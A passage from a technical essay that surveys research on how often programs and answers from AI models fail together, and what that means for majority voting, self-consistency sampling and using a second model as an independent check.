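On this task, the agents' programs were better individually but worse as checks on one another. When one student program failed, a second failed on the same input about 2% of the time, compared with 15% for the agents' programs. Outliers don't explain why voting helped the students' programs more. Littlewood and colleagues found that the students' gain fell from 19-fold to 11-fold without their worst program, while the agents' gain nearly disappears without theirs.

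The students' programs also failed together for more varied reasons (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), while the agents' failures overlapped almost entirely because of one mistake about circles.

This makes the comparison fragile. If only 9 of the 48 programs had contained the circle fault instead of 18, a majority of three would have failed on about 36 inputs per million, about the same as the students' 37. A somewhat different choice of models might have produced that result, and so might another run of the same models, because Ron and colleagues ran each combination of system, model and language only once. They report that none of the programs written with Codex failed, but that record may not be dependable, because a Codex program in Python failed about 10,000 times per million inputs in the slightly different collection that Shape of Code reran.

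The inputs differ too. Knight and Leveson generated theirs to match what engineers at Boeing considered realistic use, while Ron and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the whole permitted range. Flat triangles may be more common in one set than in the other, which would change how often the same faulty program fails.

Averages also poorly reflect what most users would see. In the million tests, 56% of the agents' programs never failed, so voting could not improve on them. A user who picked one program at random therefore had a 56% chance of seeing no failures, and voting raised that chance only to 68%. The threefold gain in the average comes largely from protection against one very bad program.

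The task may also have been in the models' training data. Monperrus, one of the three researchers, helped adapt the 1986 specification in 2016, and students have since posted their solutions online. One example is *Decide* by daDevBoat, a Java program that a group of five wrote as an assignment. If the models were trained on such solutions, the agents may have written better programs than they would for an unfamiliar task. They may also have reproduced the same mistakes from the same public code, in which case keeping the agents apart during the experiment would not have made their programs independent.

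## Comparing many samples from one model

Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language once. An easier way to get several versions is to give one model the same specification many times. A language model chooses each piece of its text partly at random, so the programs differ, and using a fresh session for each one keeps them from influencing one another. This form of reimplementation takes the least effort because it needs no second model or human programmer, but it also has the most similar authors, since the same model writes every program.

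### Grouping programs by their outputs

The basic procedure is short:

1. Draw a number of programs from the model, often between 10 and 100, and discard any that don't compile.
2. Collect test inputs, for which nobody needs to know the right outputs.
3. Run every program on every input and list its outputs, treating a crash as one more kind of output.
4. Put programs with identical lists in the same group.
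5. Return a program from the largest group, or return nothing if that group is too small.

Choosing the largest group, whatever its size, is a plurality vote. A majority vote requires more than half of the programs to agree.

Suppose the insurer draws five programs and runs them on three small made-up payment files. File 1 has an exchange rate for every year, file 2 includes a payment whose rate is only in the correction file, and file 3 includes a refund.

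| Program | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 250 | 180 |
| B | 300 | 250 | 180 |
| C | 300 | 200 | 180 |
| D | 300 | crash | 180 |
| E | 300 | 250 | 220 |

A and B form a group of two, and each of the others is in its own group. A plurality vote returns A or B, which are right on all three files. A majority vote returns nothing, because A and B are only 40% of the programs. Some methods give credit for partial agreement by counting how often each program's outputs match the others'. A matches B on three files and each of the others on two, for a score of 9. B also scores 9, C and D score 7, and E scores 6. Partial credit helps when there are many inputs, because two good programs may differ on one odd case, and strict grouping would then separate them.

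The procedure grew out of self-consistency, in which a model solves a problem many times and a script returns the most common final answer. With 40 samples, self-consistency raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so researchers who adapted the idea to code compared outputs instead. Jiang, Yi and Zhu review the early methods in *Semantic Voting* (2026). DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) sampled up to a million programs and grouped them by output. MBR-Exec (2022) used partial agreement between outputs. CodeT (2023) also had the model write tests, and ranked programs by how well programs and tests agreed.

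Later methods mostly change how the script chooses among groups. GenCluster (2025), which has a language model compare the groups in a tournament, reached gold-medal level at the International Olympiad in Informatics. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) did about as well or better on a set of contest problems using partial agreement alone, without the extra model calls.

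Jiang and colleagues found that the test inputs matter more than the voting rule. They drew 50 programs per task from three Gemini models on two sets of short Python tasks. Strict grouping and two forms of partial credit gave nearly the same accuracy, always above 90%. A rule that discarded every program that crashed on any input never got above 78%, because some generated inputs were outside what the task allowed and correct programs crashed on them. In a separate test of one model, voting with the task description's examples as test inputs chose a correct program about 86% of the time. That rose to about 97% when a model first listed kinds of input to try, such as an empty list, and then generated several of each.

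### A lower bound on the error rate

Disagreement between samples also gives a minimum for how often the model is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define two quantities for a task:

- The error E is the probability that a randomly drawn program returns a wrong output on a randomly drawn input.
- The incoherence I is the probability that two randomly drawn programs return different outputs on such an input.

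Measuring E takes an oracle, but measuring I only takes running the programs. If each input has one right output, two programs that differ can't both be right. The probability that they differ is therefore at most the probability that at least one is wrong, which is at most E + E. So

I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2.

The bound holds no matter how strongly the samples' failures are correlated. In the insurer's example, five programs form ten pairs, and comparing each pair on three files gives 30 comparisons. The outputs differ in 11 of them, so I is 37% and the error must be at least 18%. The actual error is 20%, because 3 of the 15 outputs are wrong.

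The bound is usually much looser than that. Suppose each program is wrong on an input with probability θ, and all wrong outputs are the same. Two programs then differ with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is 18% whether θ is 0.1 or 0.9. Incoherence can therefore be the same for a model that is usually right and one that usually makes the same mistake, and it is zero if the model always makes that mistake.

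Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models available in mid-2025 on two sets of short Python tasks, 426 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. For each task, they drew ten programs from each model and generated 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's own test inputs. They flagged a task if the programs' outputs disagreed on any input. This check flagged an average of 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where they found a wrong output. Ranking the models by how many tasks showed disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking by how many showed errors, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

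Incoherence did much worse as an estimate of the error rate. Its average on MBPP was 12%, which guarantees an average error of at least 6%, but the actual average error was 30%. Incoherence is therefore better for warning of errors than for estimating their rate. Ranking models by incoherence also needs caution, because a model that wrote the same wrong program every time would rank first.

Sampling more programs per task exposes more of the faulty tasks. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of them, ten exposed 72%, and fifty exposed 81%. The whole benchmark cost about $44 with fifty programs per task, compared with $9 with ten.

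In theory, the alarm has no false positives, but only if each input has exactly one right output. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a task that doesn't meet this condition. The task is to replace the question marks in a string so that it contains the letters of another string in order. For "??" and "a", both "aa" and "ab" are right.

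### Programs that are wrong in the same way every time

About a third of the faulty tasks in the experiment by Valentin and colleagues raised no alarm. More programs or inputs would have exposed some of them, but with fifty programs, almost a fifth still raised no alarm. On MBPP tasks with no observed disagreement, the programs returned a wrong output 19% of the time on average. Some of these outputs may have been wrong only according to the benchmark, since Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference programs incorrect.

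How much agreement is worth varies a great deal between models. These are the HumanEval results for three of the 16:

| Model | Faulty tasks flagged | Error on all tasks | Error where no samples disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate of the three models, but agreement among its samples was very weak evidence that they were correct. When samples agreed, Llama's were wrong less often than Claude's, partly because Llama's agreed only on easier tasks. DeepSeek R1 was nearly as accurate as Claude, but its mistakes varied much more from sample to sample, so comparing samples is not necessarily a poor check on an accurate model.

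Wrong groups are more common on harder tasks. Dai and colleagues drew 30 programs per programming-contest problem from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest group was wrong in 52% of cases, and in most of these the model hadn't produced a single right program. In 12% of the cases with at least one right program, a wrong group was larger than every right one. On the string task above, 23% of GPT-4o's programs made the same mistake of not moving along the target string, and only 7% were right. At those rates, drawing more programs makes it more certain that the wrong group will be larger than the right one.

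The size of the largest group can give some warning that the vote has passed over a correct program. In the Gemini experiment, the largest group typically contained 38 to 48 of the 50 programs, but it averaged only about 26 when this happened. The 119 failures of this kind occurred on just 52 tasks, 34 of which had them in more than one setting.

Dai and colleagues try to reduce shared mistakes by also giving the model a reversed task, such as finding which inputs lead to a given output. They accept a program only if it is consistent with a solution to the reversed task. On one set of contest problems, the accepted programs were right about 7 percentage points more often than those accepted when at least half of the sample agreed. The method used about five times as many tokens (pieces of text that the model processes) as a plurality vote. It sometimes failed because the model solved the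 reversed task by calling its own solution to the original one, so both solutions contained the same mistake.

### Why the samples share mistakes

Samples from one AI model fit Eckhardt and Lee's model almost exactly, because each program is a separate draw from the same population. Bay and Yearick (2026) checked this in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using published answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, to 500 competition mathematics problems. The correlation between samples' successes was about 0.0007 within a single problem and 0.40 across problems, similar to the pattern in the estimation experiments described earlier. The samples make the same mistake because the model gives that mistake a high probability each time.

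A model generates every sample with the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) and from the same specification, so an interpretation that is likely in one is likely in all. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports an example from outside programming, in which a majority vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.4% on questions about videos, compared with 78.5% for a single call. The runs repeated the same misreadings, such as counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

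Samples also tend to use the same algorithm. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) drew 50 solutions from each of 24 models on 1,000 contest problems and estimated how many distinct algorithms they contained. The most varied model scored 4.8, and human solutions scored 14.3, even with about half as many programs per problem. The models tended to use the approach most popular among people. Programs that use the same algorithm can still contain different small mistakes, but they have to handle the same difficult cases.

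When a model reasons before answering, it makes fewer errors, but its wrong answers match more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. The probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched, which is s in the earlier formulas, rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A user is therefore better off with reasoning on, but agreement between samples is weaker evidence of a correct answer on the problems that remain hard.

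### What temperature can change

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The software divides the model's score for each possible next token by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities. If one option is nine times as likely as another at T = 1, it is 9^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. With only those two options, the more likely one has a probability of 99% at T = 0.5, 90% at T = 1 and 75% at T = 2. It stays the more likely one at any temperature, and at T = 0 the software always chooses it.

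A higher temperature makes a model produce its less likely answers more often. In the GPT-4o test on MBPP, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the share of faulty tasks flagged from 54% to 81%. But a higher temperature doesn't add knowledge that the model lacks. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) found in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* that a small Qwen3 model had nearly the same average accuracy across temperatures.

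Wu and colleagues argue that a model solves different hard problems at different temperatures. In their example, 2 of 1,024 samples solved a problem at a temperature of 0.7 and none did at 0.9. A difference that small could easily be chance. Even if it is real, two correct answers among 1,024 help only if someone can recognise them, because a vote would select any wrong answer that appeared more often.

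### Where voting stops improving

As the number of samples grows, each output's share of the votes approaches its probability. A plurality vote therefore settles on the model's most probable output, and accuracy levels off at the share of tasks on which that output is right. In the Llama-3.2-1B data, Bay and Yearick found that a single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 samples, and increasing the number to 256 barely changed it, although 88% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 256 samples.

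More than half of the samples were right on only 20% of those problems. The plurality vote was right on 45% because wrong answers were often scattered over many values. Requiring a majority would lose more than half of the plurality vote's correct answers, but it would also accept fewer wrong ones.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering it on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34% to 37%, but it made a right answer less likely on 57% of the questions. The average rose because a minority of questions had large gains. Even on the questions where its samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Multiple-choice questions are a severe test of voting because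 wrong answers often match.

How often the chosen output is wrong depends mainly on how hard the tasks are for the model.

| Source | Model and tasks | Samples per task | Chosen output wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Gemini 3 and 3.1, short Python tasks | 50 | 1–9% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 10,000 | 13% |
| Dai and colleagues | Three models, contest programming | 30 | 52% |
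| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.2-1B, competition mathematics | 256 | 55% |
| Launer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, contest programming | 64 | 59% |
| Bahuguna | Qwen2.5-7B, graduate science questions | 64 | 63% |

The best models of late 2026 would do much better on these tasks, but people also give them harder ones.

More samples can still help after voting has levelled off, if someone investigates the disagreements. Suppose each program has a 10% chance of finding the insurer's correction file and otherwise drops the 2020 payments. A vote among ten programs will almost certainly return the wrong total, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will return a different total. With 30 programs, the chance is 96%. Anyone who investigates the difference will find the missing rate. More samples also produce more false leads. If each program has a 5% chance of an unrelated slip, there is a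 79% chance that at least one of 30 will contain one, even when the most common total is right.

If the model never finds the correction file, all its programs will agree on the wrong total, no matter how many the insurer samples. A model's own uncertainty does not reveal its confident mistakes, so *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model.

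## Using different models, programming languages and prompts

If one model always leaves out the insurer's correction file, the insurer can get the second version from another model, or keep the same model and change the programming language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues tried all three on the same problems. A different model reduced shared failures noticeably, a different language reduced them a little, and a different prompt hardly mattered. Even with the best combinations, the versions were far from independent.

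### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

The problems come from a collection of 1,651 programming-contest tasks. Nogueira and colleagues dropped 824 because existing AI-written programs mostly failed them badly, 342 because the programs mostly solved them, 255 because the reference solutions were short, and six because they allowed more than one correct output. Twelve models then wrote programs for the remaining 224 in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. One prompt asked only for a solution, another told the model to reason step by step, and a third asked for something unconventional. Five samples per combination gave 900 programs per problem, or about 200,000 in total.

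Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input the task allows. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions. Programs first had to pass three basic tests, and 40.8% of the programs didn't. Another 40.2% passed every test. The evidence on shared failures comes from the remaining 19.0%, which passed the basic tests but failed at least one other test.

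Pairs of C++ programs written by the same model had an average similarity of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for pairs written by different models. Using the same prompt raised the similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03. But programs that look different can still fail on the same inputs, so Nogueira and colleagues measured shared failures separately.

### Scoring shared failures pair by pair

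Knight and Leveson's z covers a whole collection of programs at once. Nogueira and colleagues calculate a similar score for each pair of faulty programs. If there are T tests and the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of them, independent failures would overlap on an average of E = F₁F₂/T tests. The overlap then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes picking tests at random without picking any test twice. If O is the observed overlap, the score is

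Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)).

Suppose two programs each fail two of ten tests. The expected overlap is 0.4 tests. Z is 3 if they fail the same two tests and −0.75 if they have no failures in common.

The average score rose from 2.04 on the ordinary tests to 3.39 on the edge cases. The share of pairs that failed together significantly more often than expected by chance rose from 65.9% to 71.8%.

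The two averages are not on the same scale, because Z equals the correlation φ multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. A perfect match scores 3 with ten tests and about 4.5 with 21. The averages therefore correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, so failures are more alike on edge cases, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the Z scores. With so few tests, a high score for a single pair can also be weak evidence. If two programs each fail one of ten tests, they have a one-in-ten chance of failing the same one by coincidence, and that match would score 3.

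The baseline also does not account for differences in difficulty between tests. Nogueira and colleagues analyse the edge cases separately to reduce this problem, but tests within each group still differ in difficulty.

The differences between types of program pair are more informative than the overall level of the scores. Two programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than two from different models on ordinary tests, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. The difference between same-prompt and different-prompt pairs was 0.03. Python programs scored 2.34 with one another but only 1.88 with Java programs, perhaps because Python programmers and models rely on the same libraries. Switching between compiled languages helped less, as C++ and Rust programs scored 2.08 with each other. Ron and colleagues had similar results with coding agents, whose circle fault occurred in all three languages.

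The choice of models made the largest difference. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash together scored only 0.80, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40.

### How much voting gained

Nogueira and colleagues then formed groups of three and five programs and took a majority vote on every test. A group solved a problem only if a majority of its programs passed each test. The measure they call redundancy effectiveness compares the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have brought:

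effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

Suppose single programs solve 80% of problems, a vote among independent programs would solve 90%, and the actual vote solves 84%. Voting has gained four of the ten possible percentage points, so its effectiveness is 0.4. To estimate how reliable a vote would be if the programs were independent, the researchers use each program's share of passed tests as its chance of passing any one test, again assuming that the tests are equally hard.

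The average reliability was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for a group of three and 0.91 for a group of five. Effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. If failures had been independent, a vote among five programs would have reached a reliability of roughly 0.95. The single-program figure of 0.88 is puzzling because only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the others. Averaging over problems instead of programs may explain part of the gap, but the comparisons between groups are safer to rely on than the absolute figures.

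| What the group has in common | Same, three versions | Mixed, three versions | Same, five versions | Mixed, five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The mixed columns are alike because most groups picked at random are mixed in every respect. By this measure, all twelve models did better in groups of three with other models than in groups with only their own programs.

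Same-model groups of five had a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups, but voting added less to the same-model groups. Their programs were better to begin with, because strong models got more programs past the basic tests and so supplied more of these groups.

No mixture beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had 0.97. Five-version groups that combined two weak models, Ministral 3 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, were even less reliable than their average member.

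This is a good argument against letting a weaker model vote with a stronger one, but the insurer could still use the weaker model's program only to flag differences in output. It is unclear how many errors this comparison would miss, because Nogueira and colleagues recorded whether each program passed a test but not whether different programs gave the same wrong output.

### One mistake with many symptoms

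To find the mistakes behind the failures, Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs for fifteen problems. In one problem, a program has to decide whether values on a grid are connected. Most of the 34 partly correct programs for this problem used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values were. They shared this underlying fault even though the 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote 11 of the 34, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote six.

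The shared fault was easier to see on other tasks. Many programs for one task counted through every step instead of using a single formula, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Of the 254 programs with this fault, 209 came from four models and none came from the strongest models. Programs for another task reserved too much memory and crashed.

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that different failure patterns can create an illusion of diversity. Programs that fail differently can indeed share the same fault, but comparing their outputs can still expose a shared mistake, like the one about the grid, if it affects each program on different inputs. Time-outs and crashes are visible even without a second program.

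Most of the twelve models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the problems date from 2021 or earlier, so the training data may have included some of them. Contest problems also have unusually clear specifications. Nogueira and colleagues argue that these problems are therefore a best case for independence, since real tasks add ambiguities that several authors can misread. However, the selection removed easy problems, on which a second version would have found little to correct but would rarely have been wrong.

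### Whether stronger models share more errors

In the contest study, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Two studies from 2025 point in the opposite direction.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

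More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often. In the regression, when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate of matching wrong answers rises by 13 to 14 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 5 on the larger. Having the same developer adds 2 points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. Some matches are hard to explain by a shared origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

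Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It asks how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed probability of agreement. The researchers calculate it from the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so a confident match counts for more than a narrow one. The chance level c_exp assumes that each model is right on a random share of the questions and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. For questions with k options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, that gives

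c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would be expected to agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

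Part of the conflict with the contest study comes from the choice of pairs. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, whereas a strong model in the contest study mostly met weaker ones. Unequal error rates limit how high a correlation can go. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the limit for two error rates p₁ and p₂:

ρ_max = (min(p₁, p₂) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

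If a strong program fails one test in ten and a weak program fails that test and four others, their correlation is only 0.33, the highest possible for those failure rates. Their Z is 1.0, which is low for the study, even though the weak program cannot expose the strong program's only error. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also differ greatly in strength, with 80% of GPT-OSS's programs fully correct compared with 45% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

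Unequal quality can't be the whole explanation, because that pair also had the highest redundancy effectiveness, 0.59 with three versions. But pairs of strong models were only moderately effective. The contest study therefore provides good evidence that strong models fail differently from weak ones, but much less evidence that strong models fail differently from one another.

The studies also measure different things. Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is the probability s from the earlier formulas. Nogueira and colleagues measure whether two faulty programs fail on the same tests. As models improve, they may fail together less often while a larger share of their remaining errors match. Althoubi found that reasoning has this effect within a single model. Errors in an answer key would add to this effect, because good models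 that give the same correct answer would all be marked wrong.

None of these baselines gives each question its own difficulty. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained their trend and found models only slightly more alike on harder questions. But Jo and colleagues found that most of the excess correlation in similar leaderboard data shrank once every question had its own difficulty. Similarity between models may still rise with capability, but the size of the rise depends on the baseline.

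The answer format also matters, because models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when there are only a few options. Models may also favour particular letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) rotated the options and found that much of the shared structure in the errors of 24 models followed the letters. But this effect came mainly from one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain why accurate models make the same errors.

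### Newer models and open questions

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) is the newest broad measurement. It tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2%). On hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same 5 of 63 (7.9%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

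Chen then asked models the same graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With options, all 79 questions got a correct answer from at least one model. Without them, 10 questions got no correct answers, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. When many models take a multiple-choice test, some will guess right, so the results can understate how often all models fail.

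Correlations between pairs of models also understate the risk that every model in a large group fails on the same problem. The pairwise figures predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual share. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of problems, and each fails independently on 10% of the rest. Adding models after the third then barely helps, because two models both fail on 5.95% of problems, three all fail on 5.1%, and ten all fail on 5.0%.

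Chen writes that the strongest models increasingly fail together on open-ended tasks. But the measurements cover one collection of models at one point in time, so they show that such failures persist in 2026, not that they are becoming more common. They also count wrong answers regardless of whether those answers match.

Agreement between two models can be more trustworthy even when a larger share of their errors match, if they are both wrong less often. Suppose two weaker models are both right on 60% of tasks and both wrong on 20%, and half of those wrong answers match. About 14% of their agreed answers are wrong. If two stronger models are both right on 90% of tasks and both wrong on 5%, and 80% of those wrong answers match, only about 4% of their agreed answers are wrong. But people give stronger models harder work. If the stronger models are both right on only 60% of these harder tasks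 and both wrong on 20%, their higher match rate makes about 21% of their agreed answers wrong.

### Picking the second model

Whether two models come from different developers is only a rough guide to how differently they fail. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on whether fixed claims were true or false. They used both the models' written answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They call it a false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. The rate of false agreement depends on how often each model accepts false claims and how strongly the two models' errors are correlated.

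With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' acceptance of false claims averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, that difference lowers the rate at which both accept the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured rates averaged 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another kind of probe, mixing families slightly increased the rate, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing pairs on tasks with known answers is a much better way to choose them than going by developer.

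The models' accuracy matters at least as much as their variety. Chen compared the majority vote of every possible group of three from 15 models (455 groups) with the group's best member. On average the vote was 2 percentage points worse on an easy set of questions and 10 points worse on a hard one, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, a mixed group of three beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on the hard set. A similar test in mathematics showed a gain of 2 points, which could be due to chance.

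The benefit of adding more models diminishes quickly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label the same 1,000 or so items, and their average pairwise correlation of 0.39 made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. It also reports that all nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the models were independent.

A group of models can nevertheless produce many right answers that a vote discards. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, tested ten small models on writing and repairing code. Choosing perfectly among their programs would have solved up to 83% more problems than the best single model. Choosing programs that resembled the others often selected a common mistake, which the researchers call the "popularity trap". Keeping programs that differed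 from one another achieved up to 95% of the possible gain. The researchers compared the programs' code, not their outputs, and the selected programs still had to be tested, so this method does not replace an oracle.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This is a metamorphic relation applied to two models at once. The test misses consistent mistakes, such as accepting "larger" and rejecting "smaller". Among the written answers, it detected between 30% and 78% of false agreements, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

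### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models come from three different developers, but their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

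The correlations are less striking than they look, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Spiro defines a forecast's error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so the errors would correlate even if the forecasts were unrelated. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, for events that happen half the time. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.083, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

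*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that, in the estimation experiments described earlier, two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflated that figure. Measures that limit their influence gave about 0.65, and removing the tendency for errors to depend on the size of the answer left 0.60 to 0.69. Errors were not noticeably more alike between models from the same family. Correcting for probable mistakes in the answer key made little difference, so these models seem to misjudge the same quantities in the same direction.

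In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Llama model trade in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was right. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference well within chance. Using 40 copies didn't help. The correlation was almost the same when copies answered without seeing a market price, so following the price was not the main cause. Across four model families, the correlation between different models' errors was 0.40, which would make ten models equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

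The researchers traced part of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models with 8 billion parameters, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. With 70 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75 even as accuracy improved by 10 percentage points. The models were answering questions from TruthfulQA, not forecasting real events. That benchmark is built around popular misconceptions, which probably makes errors more alike than they would be on ordinary tasks.

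### Asking for a different method

Prompts may have failed to add diversity in the contest study because asking for an "unconventional" program leaves the model free to use its usual method in unusual code. A more specific prompt can require a different algorithm.

Jangra and Muresan tried several ways to make models vary their algorithms, including raising the temperature and repeatedly asking for a solution unlike the previous ones. The best method reached 70.5% of the variety in human solutions, while the most varied model without special instructions reached about a third. Pooling ordinary solutions from 24 models added less variety than giving one model a suitable prompt. The models could not reproduce the full range of human solutions even when told which human strategies to follow.

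Repeated requests in one session leave earlier solutions in the model's context, so it is safer to use several fresh sessions and name a different method in each. Jangra and Muresan cite an experiment on 11 tasks in which irrelevant details, such as a team's name, changed which algorithm a model chose. Naming the algorithm in the prompt was the most reliable way to control that choice.

For judgement questions, changing a model's role may help more than changing its method. Begin and colleagues gave ten agents roles such as sceptic and domain expert, which lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. This is less certain to work for programs, since prompts made little difference in Nogueira and colleagues' study.

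Different algorithms also don't guarantee different failures. One of the insurer's programs could convert each payment to euros and then add them up, while another adds up each year's dollars and then converts the totals. If both match years to rates with an inner join, both lose 2020. The difference has to affect the step where the mistake is likely. The insurer could ensure this by telling one author to look up every year's rate separately and stop if one is missing, but it would already have to suspect a gap in the file. Jangra and Muresan counted algorithms, not shared failures, so their results don't establish how much protection a forced change of method brings. An unfamiliar method may also make a program less reliable, which can cancel out the benefit of variety.

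### Rewriting one reference program

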